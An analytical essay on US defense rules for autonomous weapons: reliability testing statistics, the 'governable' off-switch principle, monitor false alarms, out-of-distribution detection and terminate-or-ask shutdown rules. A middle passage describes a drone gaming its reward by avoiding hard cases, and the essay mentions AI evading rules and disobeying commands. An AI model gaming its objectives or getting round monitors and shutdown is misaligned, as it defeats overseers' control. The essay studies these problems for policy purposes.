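A hypothetical weapon attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 ordinary encounters but always attacks a certain heated decoy. If the trials include no such decoys, it has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 of them without a failure. If an enemy then discovers the weakness and puts decoys in a fifth of all encounters, the failure rate rises to about 20 percent, or 200 times the bound that the trials seemed to establish. The trials were sound, but their bound applied only to encounters without decoys.

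The enemy also makes failures depend on each other, which doesn't happen in a test with fixed conditions. People repeat a trick that works, so after a decoy succeeds once, the next failure becomes much more likely.

A software update changes the weapon itself, so the assumption of unchanged conditions no longer holds. Suppose engineers test ten successive versions of the software and run 300 trials on each without a failure. Only 300 of those 3,000 trials used the version that troops will use. Unless the engineers can show that the changes between versions did not affect reliability, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 100.

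Updates also make trials less independent, because every trial of one version shares any faults the update introduced. When testers estimate how often updates introduce a serious fault, each update is effectively one trial, even if they run the new version 300 times. Ten updates without a serious fault rule out only a fault rate above about 26 percent.

AI that keeps learning in the field can change without anyone updating it, so the Department of Defense warns that its test results are "only a snapshot". The department's example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then have to check whether it still crosses brown ground when it should.

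### Current test guidance

The most detailed binding rules are in Manual 5000.101, which the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approved in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled systems, not only weapons, so it can also apply to software that suggests targets but falls outside the directive's scope.

The manual's most useful requirement is a set of test data that developers never see. Developers who have seen the test data can tune a model to it, even unintentionally. The test set must share no examples with the data used to build the model, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases. It should also grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which troops will use the system.

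For a drone that picks out enemy vehicles, testers would first need access to the training data and the model, so the program office has to write that access into the contract early. They would test the classifier on their own images, withheld from training, perhaps from terrain missing from the training data. Then they would test the whole drone with its crew. The Department of Defense wants testers to consider whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can react to unexpected behavior in time. Survivability tests must include attempts to fool the AI and corrupt its data. The program also has to set criteria for retesting after fielding and watch for "data drift", a gradual change in the inputs.

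The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate, so two programs could follow it and still gather very different amounts of evidence. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The Department plans to add them when test procedures mature. Until then, a weapon that uses either still has to meet Section 3, but the manual doesn't explain how to test whether it does.

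Two guidebooks from 2025 offer more practical advice. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks describe how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI, and the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers machines that act physically. The autonomous systems guidebook recommends that testers apply the directive's principles even to systems that are not weapons.

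The Department is still changing its test policies. In March 2026 it issued a manual on cyber testing during development (Jamison 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has urged the Department to test weapons in repeated cycles using "digital twins", which are detailed virtual copies of a system. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, officials planned to revise the general test policies by the end of the year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the White House memorandum of June 2026 calls for yearly reviews of the directive, so Section 3 could also change regularly.

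### Whether testing alone can meet the directive

The Defense Innovation Board saw the problem in 2019, when it proposed the AI principles. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* quotes its warning that traditional testing is "insufficient" for AI weapons that are probabilistic and keep learning. With the statistics filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The directive requires sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
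2. When a wrong engagement could kill many people, sufficient confidence means confidence in a very low failure rate.
3. Trials can establish a very low rate only if there are thousands of them and they resemble the conditions of use.
4. The conditions of use are too numerous to sample well, and enemies and updates keep changing them.
5. So trials alone cannot provide the confidence that the directive requires.

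The directive supports the second premise by tying the standard of testing to "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". But the Department has published no general figure for an acceptable failure rate. If officials accepted a rate of 1 in 100 for a weapon that can do little damage, 300 trials without a failure would be enough, and the argument would be much less worrying.

The fourth premise is more open to dispute. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face "billions to trillions" of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions. Just 30 yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations. But many faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them, and eight well-chosen tests can cover every possible pair of settings among those 30 conditions. Those tests could still miss a fault that needs five conditions at once.

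How far testers can rely on such shortcuts depends on the technology. Engineers who understand the physics of a missile's motor can test it at high and low temperatures and estimate well how it will perform in between. Machine learning may offer no comparable model of how a system behaves, according to the guidebook, so a few good results are weaker evidence about untested cases. The premise is strong for learned target recognition but much weaker for simple, well-understood machinery.

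One reply is to narrow the use. If commanders employ the drone boat only in open water, by day and against three types of craft, the number of relevant conditions might fall from 30 to 12. That leaves 4,096 combinations, which testers could cover completely in simulation. A narrower use also makes it easier to tell when the boat is operating outside it. However, the restrictions make the boat less useful, and the enemy can still bring tarpaulins into the permitted zone.

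The other reply is to use simulation. Computers can feasibly run three million trials, including situations too dangerous to stage. Simulation is especially good at finding faults, because engineers can reproduce a simulated failure on the real weapon and fix it, but it is less good at showing that no faults remain. If the simulated world contains no heated decoys, no number of runs will show whether the weapon falls for them. Engineers have to check the simulator against live trials, and even if it correctly predicts the outcomes of 300 trials, it could still be wrong in about 1 case in 100. The guidebook therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much.

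Both replies reduce the gap, and for a simple weapon with a narrow job they may close it. The argument still holds for a weapon that uses learned software to choose targets near civilians and against a capable enemy. It does not show that the directive is impossible to satisfy, because the directive also relies on training, doctrine, tactics and limits on each engagement. Some of those limits are far easier to verify than a failure rate, since an inspector can see that a drone carries one warhead, while showing that the drone chooses the right target 999 times in 1,000 takes thousands of trials.

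## The governable principle and the detection of unintended behavior

Trials cannot find every fault, so some will first appear in the field, where the governable principle applies. The ability to shut off a misbehaving system is of little use unless someone or something detects the misbehavior. How hard that is depends on what "unintended" means, which the principle does not define.

### How the wording changed

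The Defense Innovation Board voted on its version at a public meeting at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* printed what appears to be the members' draft, which did not specify who or what should switch off a misbehaving system. The Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) report that deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'" and that technical difficulties made them harder. A fellow member told Breaking Defense (2019) that Danny Hillis, a computer theorist who had dialed in, "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there".

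Slashdot's *Defense Innovation Board Unveils AI Ethics Principles For the Pentagon*, a repost of a VentureBeat report, describes the amendment as a call "for human disengagement of deployed systems". The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* has looser wording that allows "human or automated" disengagement. The vote for it was unanimous, but four months later the Department of Defense adopted a third wording.

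| | Apparent draft, October 2019 | Board's final text, October 2019 | Department's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what disengages the system | Not stated | "human or automated" | Not stated |
| What triggers disengagement | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

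The Department in effect went back to the draft on the off switch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described most of the edits as lawyers' changes that kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's proposals, Navy Times reported. He also pointed out that the Department had gone further than the Board on traceability by asking that all "relevant personnel", not only technical experts, understand the technology. Navy Times nevertheless listed the removal of the words about human or automated disengagement among the changes that could prove contentious.

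That deletion mattered less than it may seem, because a system with an automatic cut-out and no button for a person would have satisfied the Board's wording, "human *or* automated". Michael McQuade, the Board member who presented the principles, told Breaking Defense that the language was neutral on whether a human, ordinary software or another AI controlled the switch. The text therefore included Hillis's word without the requirement he apparently wanted.

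The Defense Innovation Board had also decided against requiring that people be able to disable every AI system completely. A footnote in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* explains that the military already uses systems it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, so a stricter requirement for AI could constrain the military. The same footnote calls worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

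The change from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" had a larger effect. The Board meant harm broadly, including damage to the Department's own communications and decision-making, but consequences can be harmless or even welcome. If scheduling software unexpectedly finds a way to repair aircraft in half the time, that is an unintended consequence nobody would want it to avoid. Engineers who took the Department's text literally would look for anything unplanned, instead of the damage the Board's text described.

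Cutting "escalatory" did not narrow the principle, because "or other" already covered every other kind of unintended behavior, but it removed the only example of such behavior. The Board was worried that AI systems on opposing sides would react to each other so quickly that officials would have no time to find a political solution. It suggested an equivalent of stock-market circuit breakers, such as limits on the amount of force a system may use.

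When the Department reworded the Board's principle, it became less clear whether the AI itself has to do the detecting. In the Board's sentence, AI systems must possess the ability to detect unintended harm. The Department's sentence begins "The department will design and engineer AI capabilities", and the later phrase "while possessing the ability" could describe either the AI or the Department. If it describes the Department, a crew watching a screen could do all the detecting, and the software would not need its own means of detection.

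Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were partly "ethics-washing", according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. The governable principle is open to that charge to the extent that a program office can choose the least demanding interpretation. But Shanahan described it as a firm requirement, telling reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behavior.

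### NATO and the Political Declaration

America's allies adopted most of this vocabulary in NATO's AI strategy of October 2021, which lists governability as one of six principles. The strategy repeats the language about detecting unintended consequences, adds a call for appropriate human-machine interaction, and changes disengagement and deactivation into examples of steps a military might take when a system behaves in unintended ways.

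The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under the first version, which closely followed the Department's principle, states should build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems. The November 2023 revision calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and gives both abilities as examples. Neither version is legally binding.

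NATO's principle and the revised declaration are therefore less strict than the American principle, since a state could meet them with some other safeguard. There is a good reason to allow this, because switching off a ship's missile defense during an attack may be the most dangerous thing a crew can do, and returning it to manual control may be better. But neither text defines "unintended", so the states that endorsed them may disagree about what behavior their systems should detect.

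### Unintended by whose standard

McQuade explained the off switch as a remedy for "behavior that was not the intended behavior", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. This leaves open whose intention counts. It might be the one recorded in the specification, the operator's order for a particular mission, or the commander's purpose for that mission.

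Suppose an armed drone boat guards a strait before a convoy passes through. Its specification permits it to fire on small craft that approach at more than 30 knots. The operator orders it to guard the northern channel until noon, and the commander wants the convoy to get through without incident. At ten o'clock a launch carrying the pilot assigned to guide the convoy approaches at 35 knots, and the drone boat sinks it. The drone boat has met its specification and obeyed its order, but it has done the opposite of what the commander wanted.

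Suppose the boat's gun jams, so it never fires on the launch. The boat has malfunctioned according to its specification. The commander would be glad that it didn't fire, but the jam would also prevent it from firing on an enemy.

The texts offer some support for both readings. The governable principle refers to AI fulfilling its "intended functions", which sounds like the specification, and Hillis worried about behavior that gets "out of sync with the intent and goals of the designer". But the 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement by what commanders or operators did not intend. For a weapon, it makes most sense to read the principle the same way, because otherwise sinking the pilot's launch would not count as unintended behavior.

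A machine can check a specification much more easily than a purpose. Software can compare a speed with a limit and check the parts of an order that engineers can express as numbers, such as the patrol area and the finishing time. A sensor can't measure whether a patrol was completed "without incident". People therefore have to do more of the detecting when "unintended" is given a broader meaning.

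### A sensor fault, a decoy and a loophole

A sensor fault is the easiest kind of unintended behavior to detect. If a drone's laser altimeter sticks at 300 meters while the drone descends, an onboard monitor can compare the reading with satellite navigation and air pressure, find that it disagrees with both, and raise an alarm. It can do this without identifying whether ice, a loose wire or a coding error caused the fault. There is also no need to settle whose intentions count, because nobody wanted the altimeter to stick. Detection is harder if the drone has only one altimeter or if the error grows slowly, as the Patriot's timing error did before Dhahran.

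An enemy decoy is much harder to detect because nothing in the drone has broken. Suppose the enemy builds a plywood tank with a heater inside. The camera correctly registers a warm, tank-shaped object, the classifier labels it a tank with high confidence, and the drone attacks it within the permitted area. If the specification requires the drone to attack objects that look like tanks in infrared, the drone has met it, even though the operator wanted it to attack real tanks.

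A monitor that reads only the classifier's confidence would not detect the error. A radar might reveal that the object contains too little metal to be a tank, but the enemy could defeat that check by nailing sheet iron to the plywood. People outside the drone may have better evidence. If the drone reports destroying ten tanks where intelligence officers expected two, and none of the ten burned, they should suspect that it is attacking decoys.

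A system can also meet its specification while defeating its purpose. Suppose engineers train software to fly a surveillance drone over a strait, and score it on the share of ships in view that it identifies correctly. The software could learn to circle a nearby harbor full of familiar ferries, where it scores 99 percent, and to avoid the strait, where it might encounter unfamiliar ships. Hillis said that the AI systems he had built could discover "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", and the Defense Innovation Board listed "mis-specifying a goal" among the problems that testers should watch for.

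An internal monitor that uses the same score will report excellent results. An officer who glances at a map of the flight path could spot the problem in a minute. Engineers could then add a rule that the drone must cover the whole strait, and the monitor could check that rule. But they could do this only after a person had compared the drone's behavior with its purpose, and the software might find a way around the new rule too.

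### Misses and false alarms

A monitor that can detect a problem will still make mistakes. It can miss a wrong engagement, or it can raise an alarm about a sound one. Suppose that 1 engagement in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of the wrong ones but also raises an alarm in 2 percent of the sound ones. Over 100,000 engagements, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
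|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagements | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound engagements | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, which is about 4.5 percent. The monitor is fairly accurate, but sound engagements are so much more common than wrong ones that 2 percent of them far outnumber 95 percent of the others. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

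P(wrong, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the 97,907 engagements without an alarm, only 5 go wrong, or about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 before anyone consulted the monitor.

Stopping for alarms can still be worthwhile even if most are false. An automatic rule that stops every engagement with an alarm would prevent 95 wrong attacks but cause 1,998 needless stops, or about 21 for each wrong attack prevented. The rule is worth having if a wrong attack is more than 21 times as bad as a needless stop. For a drone that hunts supply trucks, it probably is, because the truck may still be there tomorrow, while an attack on a bus full of civilians can't be undone. For a ship's missile defense, a needless stop might let a missile through, so the same rule could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

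The effect of false alarms also depends on what "deactivate" means. If an alarm cancels one attack, the drone loses about 2 percent of its sound engagements. If an alarm grounds the drone until a technician has inspected it, a drone with no fault has about a 64 percent chance of being grounded within 50 engagements, and a commander would soon have very few in the air.

Having a crew review the alarms avoids automatic mistakes, but people who see 21 false alarms for every real one are likely to start dismissing them. If the crew dismissed nine in ten alarms without properly checking them, the monitor would stop only about 10 of the 100 wrong engagements, even though it would still detect 95 percent of them.

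One way engineers could improve these numbers is to make the monitor less sensitive. But for half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent with no loss in the catch rate, and in practice a less sensitive monitor also misses more unintended behavior.

They could instead add a second monitor with the same error rates and stop an engagement only if both raise an alarm. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, they would catch about 90 of the 100 wrong engagements and raise only 40 false alarms, so about 69 percent of the joint alarms would be real. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two image classifiers trained on the same photographs may well both mistake the same plywood decoy for a real tank, in which case the second monitor adds very little.

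A third option is to count alarms over time. Suppose a drone shuts down when three of its last ten engagements have raised an alarm. If 2 percent of sound engagements raise false alarms independently of one another, fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups of ten sound engagements would trigger the rule. A persistent fault that makes every engagement wrong would almost certainly trigger it within four or five engagements. The rule suits a weapon that might repeat a mistake until it runs out of ammunition, but the weapon will have made at least three wrong attacks before it stops, so the rule would not have saved the crew of the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003.

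All of this assumes that the Department knows the monitor's catch rate, which is difficult to measure. If wrong engagements occur once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 100,000 trials to observe 100 of them. They can save time by causing faults on purpose, for example by covering a camera lens, but a 95 percent catch rate measured this way applies only to the faults they thought of. The rate for other faults could be much lower.

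### How well learned systems recognize unfamiliar inputs

One partial solution is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for unfamiliar inputs instead of known faults. An image classifier trained on European tanks may be unreliable on vehicles absent from its training data, so a monitor could flag any picture that differs too much from that data. The Defense Innovation Board asked for something similar when it wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and must detect when they leave their intended domain of use. It added that this matters less for mature systems in low-risk jobs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on the problem.

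The results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar input differs from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors on common sets of images. In its largest tests, the classifiers had learned 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, and the detectors had to separate new pictures of those categories from pictures of other things. The usual score is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

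The simplest detector flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. It scored about 85 percent when the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training categories, and about 76 percent when they looked similar. Several better detectors scored above 90 percent on the very different images, but most stayed below 80 percent on the similar ones. These lower scores are a problem for a monitor that has to detect decoys, because an enemy builds a decoy to look as familiar as possible.

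These figures are from 2023, and newer detectors may do better. Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) doubt that the usual improvements will be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines detectors that rely on the confidence or internal features of an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever distinguishes cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to have some of those features, so the classifier can be very confident that the airplane is a cat.

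Low confidence has the opposite weakness, since a classifier built to recognize cats may be unsure about a blurred photograph of one. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove the underlying problem. They also found other limitations in models that learn the overall distribution of images directly.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect unintended behavior, because a drone may classify a new type of truck correctly and misjudge a familiar one parked behind a fence. The Defense Innovation Board noted that AI can produce recommendations that are "effective but appear unorthodox to humans", so a monitor that stopped everything unusual would also stop some effective ones.

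The Board also suggested that operators automatically test systems that keep learning after deployment, using hypothetical cases to see whether the systems have become biased or brittle. If operators know the right answers to these cases, they can compare the system's output with them, which they often can't do during a real mission. Such tests can show that a classifier has become worse since last month, but they are less useful for deciding whether an object currently on the screen is a plywood decoy.

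### Detecting what nobody foresaw

A more basic objection to the governable principle is that it requires people to detect what they did not foresee. Engineers can program a monitor to look only for signs of trouble they have thought of. The Board admitted that AI systems "may fail in surprising ways" and advised drawing up a catalog of possible failures, including enemy manipulation, influences that nobody had modeled and problems between people and machines. Such a catalog is useful, but a truly surprising failure won't be in it, except under a heading as vague as "influences that nobody had modeled".

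The objection is weaker than it looks, because a monitor can detect that something has gone wrong without identifying the cause. A thermometer shows a fever even when the patient has a disease that no doctor has described. Similarly, a monitor can register that the drone boat has left its zone, whether jamming, a coding error or a hacker sent it there. Engineers therefore have to anticipate which limit matters, but not every way the boat might cross it.

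Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the Board, described this kind of monitor as a separate system, perhaps a dedicated processor, that makes sure the main software never does certain things, Federal News Network reported. Breaking Defense adds that the monitor could be conventional if-then software, or hardware that makes an action physically impossible. Its example is the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way, regardless of why the pilot had pulled the trigger.

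Monitors that track a weapon's position or count its shots raise fewer false alarms than monitors that judge whether a target is genuine, because position and shot counts are easier to measure. This makes it more reasonable to stop the weapon automatically when it crosses a limit, which is close to the directive's requirement that the weapon either terminate the engagement or seek operator input before continuing.

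How much this helps depends on whether the failure crosses a limit. A stuck altimeter may send the drone below its minimum height, where a separate instrument can detect the breach. The attack on the plywood tank stays within every limit of place and time, and a cap on shots would only keep the drone from wasting all its missiles. The surveillance drone above the harbor breaks no limit unless someone has thought to set one that covers its behavior. An enemy can also corrupt the measurements that some limits depend on. A boat that checks its position by satellite navigation may leave its zone without detecting it if someone feeds it false signals.

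Cyber operations are harder still. Medin pointed out that people cannot limit a system's scope in cyberspace as they can in the physical world, and that linked networks can produce consequences that are hard to understand. Unlike a boat, which has a position and a fuel tank, a program that copies itself between computers may have no obvious equivalent of a patrol zone. The directive's rules on limits also do not apply to cyber operations.

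If the principle means that a system must detect every behavior its commander did not want, no existing technology can satisfy it. Engineers can satisfy a narrower version, in which each system has explicit limits and a separate monitor checks for violations, but the monitor would not catch the decoy or the drone above the harbor. Catching those requires people who know the purpose of the mission and have time to look at what the system is doing. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that such people will not always be available, because decisions are so numerous and fast that humans "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time".

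## Stopping the system by set limits, by its operator or by its supplier

When people can't watch every decision a weapon makes, they can still set limits in advance and build it to stop at them. Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of the 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

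### The terminate-or-ask rule

Suppose a crew sends out a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its task is to destroy rocket launchers in a valley before three o'clock. At two minutes to three, it finds a launcher four minutes away. Under the terminate-or-ask rule, it must either break off or get the crew's permission to strike late. The crew may have chosen the deadline because friendly troops will enter the valley at three, and the munition's sensors could not detect that plan.

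The 2012 version of the rule was looser in two ways. It set only a timeframe, so a munition that strayed outside its intended area would still have complied if it struck in time. A weapon that ran out of time also had only to "seek" operator input before continuing. Read literally, that would have allowed it to request input and then attack without a reply. The 2023 directive adds the area and the other constraints, and it replaces "seek" with "obtain", so the weapon must receive input before continuing.

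The directive describes the other constraints as environmental and operational but gives no examples. A minimum visibility or a maximum number of attacks would fit. The directive also sets no figures, so a commander can choose a time limit of 30 minutes or 30 hours.

The directive requires testing, training and doctrine to provide only "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will follow this rule, so a program office doesn't have to prove that its weapon will always stop. If the weapon needs senior review, officials must verify before formal development that its design follows the rule. The checks before fielding don't repeat this item, but they do cover performance in realistic conditions, and a sound test of that performance should expose a weapon that ignores its limits.

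### What limits on time and area achieve

A loitering munition that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes can travel 50 km in any direction. The area it could reach is a circle with that radius:

π × 50² ≈ 7,850 square km

If the crew confine the munition to a radius of 5 km, the area falls to π × 5², or about 79 square km. Cutting the radius to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth. If 200 civilian trucks that the munition might misidentify as launchers were spread evenly across the larger circle, about two would be in the smaller one.

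A time limit alone would keep the munition within 5 km only if the crew ended its flight after three minutes, which would defeat the purpose of a weapon that waits for targets. But an area limit doesn't replace a time limit, because new vehicles keep entering the area. If a road through the area carries 60 civilian trucks an hour, about 30 will pass during a half-hour search and about ten during a ten-minute one.

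The limit has to apply to the target as well as the munition. A munition at the edge of its 5 km circle with a seeker that reaches 4 km could detect a truck 9 km from the center. If it may attack anything it detects, the danger area is about 254 square km, more than three times what the crew had planned. The directive's wording supports this requirement, since a weapon that strikes outside the area has not completed its engagement within it.

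The munition needs an estimate of its position to stay within an area limit. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, it can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but an unmeasured wind of 20 km/h would push it off by a kilometer every three minutes. If it was circling 3 km inside the boundary when the jamming began, it could be outside after nine minutes. The directive doesn't specify how certain it must be that a weapon is still within its limits, so designers have to decide whether the munition stops after nine minutes or only when there is evidence that it has crossed the boundary. Stopping after nine minutes is safer, but it also allows an enemy to end the attack by jamming.

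### When communications fail

The 2023 directive doesn't explain why it dropped the 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not start choosing their own targets when they lose communications. Following that rule was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, so senior officials could still approve a drone that broke it. Under either version, a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing communications would normally need their approval.

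The 2012 and 2023 versions differ more over a drone that selects its own target by accident after losing its link. Suppose a drone is designed to wait for its operator to mark a target on a screen, but a coding error makes it attack the last vehicle in view whenever the link drops. Under the 2012 text, its designers would have broken a specific rule, and testers could have checked for the violation simply by cutting the link. Under the 2023 text, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to have an autonomous mode, so it avoids the review. Its designers must still minimize failures, including those caused by a lost link, but no clause specifies what the drone must do when the link drops.

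The terminate-or-ask rule fills only part of this gap, because it applies when a weapon can't stay within its limits, not when it loses its link. A munition that loses contact ten minutes into a 30-minute search can keep searching and attack if it stays within its time, area and other constraints. If it can't, its only option under the rule is to terminate the engagement, because it can't reach its operator.

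Making a weapon break off when it cannot get its crew's approval is sensible, but an enemy can exploit this by jamming the link. Suppose five of 20 munitions find launchers just outside their permitted area, and the crew would approve four of those attacks. If the enemy does so, all five must break off, and the jamming saves four launchers. The more often designers require a munition to get approval, the more attacks an enemy can prevent by jamming.

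A munition that breaks off its attack still carries a warhead and has to come down somewhere. It could destroy itself in the air, dive into empty ground or land for the crew to recover. The directive doesn't prescribe any of these. For a munition out of contact, the crew or the designers have to choose one before launch.

### Ending one attack or shutting everything down

The directive uses several verbs for stopping and defines none of them. Weapons "terminate" engagements, operators need clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", and the governable principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems. In practice, these can describe quite different actions. On a ship's automatic air-defense gun, they might work as follows:

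| Action | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate an engagement | Fire at one object | Automatic fire at other objects |
| Disengage a function | All automatic fire | Radar, tracking and shots that the crew approve |
| Deactivate the system | The whole system | Nothing, until the crew restart it |

The terminate-or-ask rule requires only that the gun end the current engagement or ask its operator before continuing. That is enough if the gun has reached a limit, such as the end of its permitted time, but not if its software is faulty. A gun that has misclassified a friendly helicopter as a missile may stop firing, make the same error a few seconds later and fire again. The crew would then do better to turn off automatic fire, because they would keep the radar picture and could still shoot at real missiles.

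Crews also need to know how a function comes back on. In 2003, one misunderstood order brought Patriot launchers back from standby. Designers could have reduced that risk by making it harder to restore automatic fire than to stop it, for example by requiring a second person to confirm.

### How much time an operator has

By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets its operators step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. Whether they can do so depends on how fast they react and how fast the weapon fires.

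Suppose a faulty weapon fires at a wrong target and then at another every 5 seconds. The crew need 3 seconds to detect the problem and 10 to decide what to do, and their command takes 1 second to work. The weapon stops after 14 seconds, by which time it has fired at 0, 5 and 10 seconds, making three wrong engagements. In general, if the crew take *T* seconds and the weapon fires every *s* seconds, the number of wrong engagements is

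1 + (*T* / *s*, rounded down)

An automatic cut-off after 4 seconds would let the weapon fire only once. To match it, the crew would have to decide in less than a second. Faster electronics would hardly help, because even if the command worked instantly, the crew would still take 13 seconds and the weapon would still fire three times.

If the commander could accept two wrong engagements but not three, this weapon doesn't meet the definition, even with a working stop button and an alert crew. The same crew with the same button could properly supervise a weapon that fires every 20 seconds, because they would stop it after one shot. Decision times also vary between crews. A tired crew that needs 30 seconds to decide would allow seven wrong engagements by the first weapon, so testers should measure the slowest decision times as well as the average.

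For some targets, such as an airliner, even one wrong engagement is too many, and neither the crew in this example nor the 4-second cut-off will prevent the first shot. But if the weapon fires interceptors that take 20 seconds to arrive and that the crew can destroy in flight, the crew can still stop all three after 14 seconds. It can't stop shells once a gun has fired them, so the ability to intervene depends on the ammunition as well as the controls.

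### A ship under saturation attack

Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from senior review when they counter the attacks that leave operators the least time to supervise. The exemption covers only local defense against materiel targets (equipment, not people), which limits the harm a mistake can do but doesn't give the crew more time.

In a saturation attack, stopping the system can also be more dangerous than leaving it on. Suppose 12 missiles approach a ship, one every 5 seconds for a minute, and the ship's defenses stop 90 percent of them. On average, 1.2 missiles get through. If the crew suspect that the system has misidentified a friendly helicopter and shut everything down for 30 seconds while they check, six missiles face no defense, and the average number that get through rises to 6.6.

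A narrower stop would lead to far fewer hits. The crew could block fire only in the 30-degree sector where the helicopter is flying. If the missiles come evenly from all directions, only one of the 12 would arrive through that sector, and the expected number of hits would be 2.1. The crew can do this only if the designers have provided such a control, and an enemy who learns about the gap will aim at it.

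The terminate-or-ask rule doesn't address the crew's choice between a faulty defense and no defense. The directive's condition that a weapon must still meet its "mission objectives" is more useful, since keeping the ship afloat is one of them. A good design for this case would let the crew quickly stop part of the system, so that they don't have to make that choice.

### When an enemy learns to trigger the cut-off

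An automatic cut-off doesn't depend on an alert operator or a radio link, but an enemy can study how it works. Suppose a ship's gun stops for 60 seconds whenever an approaching object transmits a friendly identification signal. This would protect friendly aircraft whose signals the radar had at first failed to detect. But an enemy able to imitate the signal could keep the gun from ever firing by sending the signal once a minute.

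Designers could base the cut-off on something harder to imitate, such as the number of rounds fired. A gun that stops after 20 engagements can't attack more than 20 wrong targets, whatever signals the enemy transmits. But an enemy who knows the number could send 20 cheap decoys and then a missile. The crew could override the cut-off and keep firing, but they would have only a few seconds to tell the missile from another decoy or a friendly aircraft.

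The directive gives designers some reason to consider how an enemy might trigger a stop. It requires hardware and software to have safeguards appropriate to the consequences if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the system, and switching off a ship's gun would be serious interference. But any stop that works without people can also work at the wrong time, and designers can't make it completely secure against an enemy without making it useless.

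### Human, automatic and combined shut-off

The argument for letting people shut the system off is that they know what the mission is for. An officer who learns by telephone that the enemy has surrendered can cancel an attack even if it breaks no limit the weapon could measure. But people are slow and may believe what the system shows them even when it is wrong, as did the Patriot operator who approved firing on a British Tornado in 2003.

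Automatic shut-off suits limits that a machine can measure and failures that happen too fast for people to react to. But false alarms can stop many sound engagements for each wrong one the shut-off prevents, and enemies can trigger it deliberately.

When a system combines a crew with an automatic cut-off, designers have to decide whether either can stop the weapon alone or both must agree. Suppose the crew would stop 70 percent of wrong engagements in time and the cut-off 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. If either can stop the weapon, together they stop 94 percent. If both must agree, they stop only 56 percent, but make far fewer needless stops. Either should be able to stop a munition that hunts trucks, since a needless stop does little harm. On a ship under attack, an automatic shutdown of the whole system could lead to the loss of the ship, so it makes sense to leave that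 decision to the crew.

The cut-off could also pause the weapon and let the crew decide whether to resume. In the earlier example, the weapon would stop after 4 seconds and one wrong engagement, and the crew could take their 10 seconds while it wasn't firing. This is probably best for most weapons that can wait. It doesn't work for a munition out of contact, for which every pause has to be final.

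### Whether a supplier may hold a switch

A company usually has no control over a missile after delivering it. An AI supplier may keep some control, because the model may run on the supplier's servers, depend on its updates or have been trained by it to refuse some requests. The governable principle does not specify whether a supplier may switch a system off.

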